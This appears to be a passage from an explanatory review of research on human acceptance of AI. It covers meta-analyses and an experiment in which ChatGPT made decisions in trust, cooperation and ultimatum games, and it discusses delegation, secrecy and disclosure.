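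In Li and colleagues' analysis, the strongest positive effect on acceptance came from thinking the AI more capable than a human, which made results 0.48 more favourable after the researchers allowed for other features of the studies. People also accepted general-purpose AI more than specialised AI, by 0.28, which may be why Landrum's "AI nurse" did no better than ChatGPT. They accepted AI that only gave advice more than AI that acted, by 0.34.

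Qin and colleagues found more favourable reactions to physical robots than to algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots got the worst reactions. Zehnle's figure rests on 13 results, so a few unusual studies could account for it.

### Facing someone else's AI and using one's own

These meta-analyses mostly compare a human and an AI in the same role, such as adviser or interviewer, and provide little evidence on whether it matters whose AI it is. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that tested this with 2,905 participants. The total of 3,552 in the paper's summary includes another 647 people who tried to tell the AI's decisions from human ones.

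Participants played five economic games for real money. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one player's decisions, but that player still received the winnings, so treating ChatGPT badly cost another person money. In some versions, ChatGPT took over at random, and in others the player could choose to hand over the decision. In most versions, the opponent made one decision in case they faced a person and another in case they faced ChatGPT.

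| Game | What participants did | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | Handed over money, which triples, hoping to get some back | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game, second player | Average amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, though cheating pays more | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperated, which pays best if both do | 76% | 70% |
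| Coordination game | Picked the most popular of five planets | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game | Average offer to the other player, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The differences are consistent but modest, and most people who trusted a person also trusted ChatGPT. Asking people for both decisions side by side may have enlarged the gap by suggesting that they should differ. In Zehnle's data, studies that had the same people react to both a human and an AI found about twice as much aversion as studies that had each person react to only one.

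First players were right to distrust ChatGPT in the trust game, where it returned little money. In the stag hunt, however, it always cooperated, so the 30% who played safe against it earned 5 points instead of the 8 they would have earned by cooperating. Participants got no feedback between games, so they could not have learned this. The decisions came from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a current model might play differently.

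Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, but prior use did not significantly reduce the losses their reactions caused. In the German experiment and in Kagan's, prior use was associated with less avoidance. The results may differ because using a chatbot for oneself teaches people little about how it will behave on someone else's behalf. The measure was also crude because it counted any earlier use, and someone who had tried ChatGPT once may have learned almost nothing.

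Yet many of the same participants let ChatGPT play for them when they had the option. They handed over 38% of their decisions when the other player would know and 41% when that player would not. They handed over the first move in the trust game most often, more than half the time, and the stag hunt decision least often, about a quarter of the time. Part of the appeal was convenience, because participants who decided for themselves also had to write a short justification.

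Secrecy increased delegation by only three percentage points, so most people who delegated would probably have done so openly, although they had some reason to hide it. Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, note that earlier research found negative attitudes towards people who use AI. Dvorak's participants also rated open delegation as slightly less appropriate than secret delegation.

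Players who could not tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as they did when they knew they faced a person, even though they expected many others to be delegating to ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that rules requiring disclosure of AI use may need to come with measures that build trust in AI, such as independent testing.

The experiment shows that people can be wary of other people's AI while being happy to use their own. The published averages do not link each player's delegation to their behaviour towards ChatGPT, so it is unclear how often the same person does both. The players who delegated may have been the ones who trusted ChatGPT.

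The distinction affects how to read the other studies. Some customers in Gartner's survey took problems to ChatGPT instead of the company's bot, and they may be avoiding only AI that they don't control. Job applicants may likewise dislike an employer's screening software and still use a chatbot to write their CVs. Pew's finding that 51% of American adults never use a chatbot is about AI that people choose to use, so it cannot show how many would refuse AI that a bank, employer or hospital had chosen for them.
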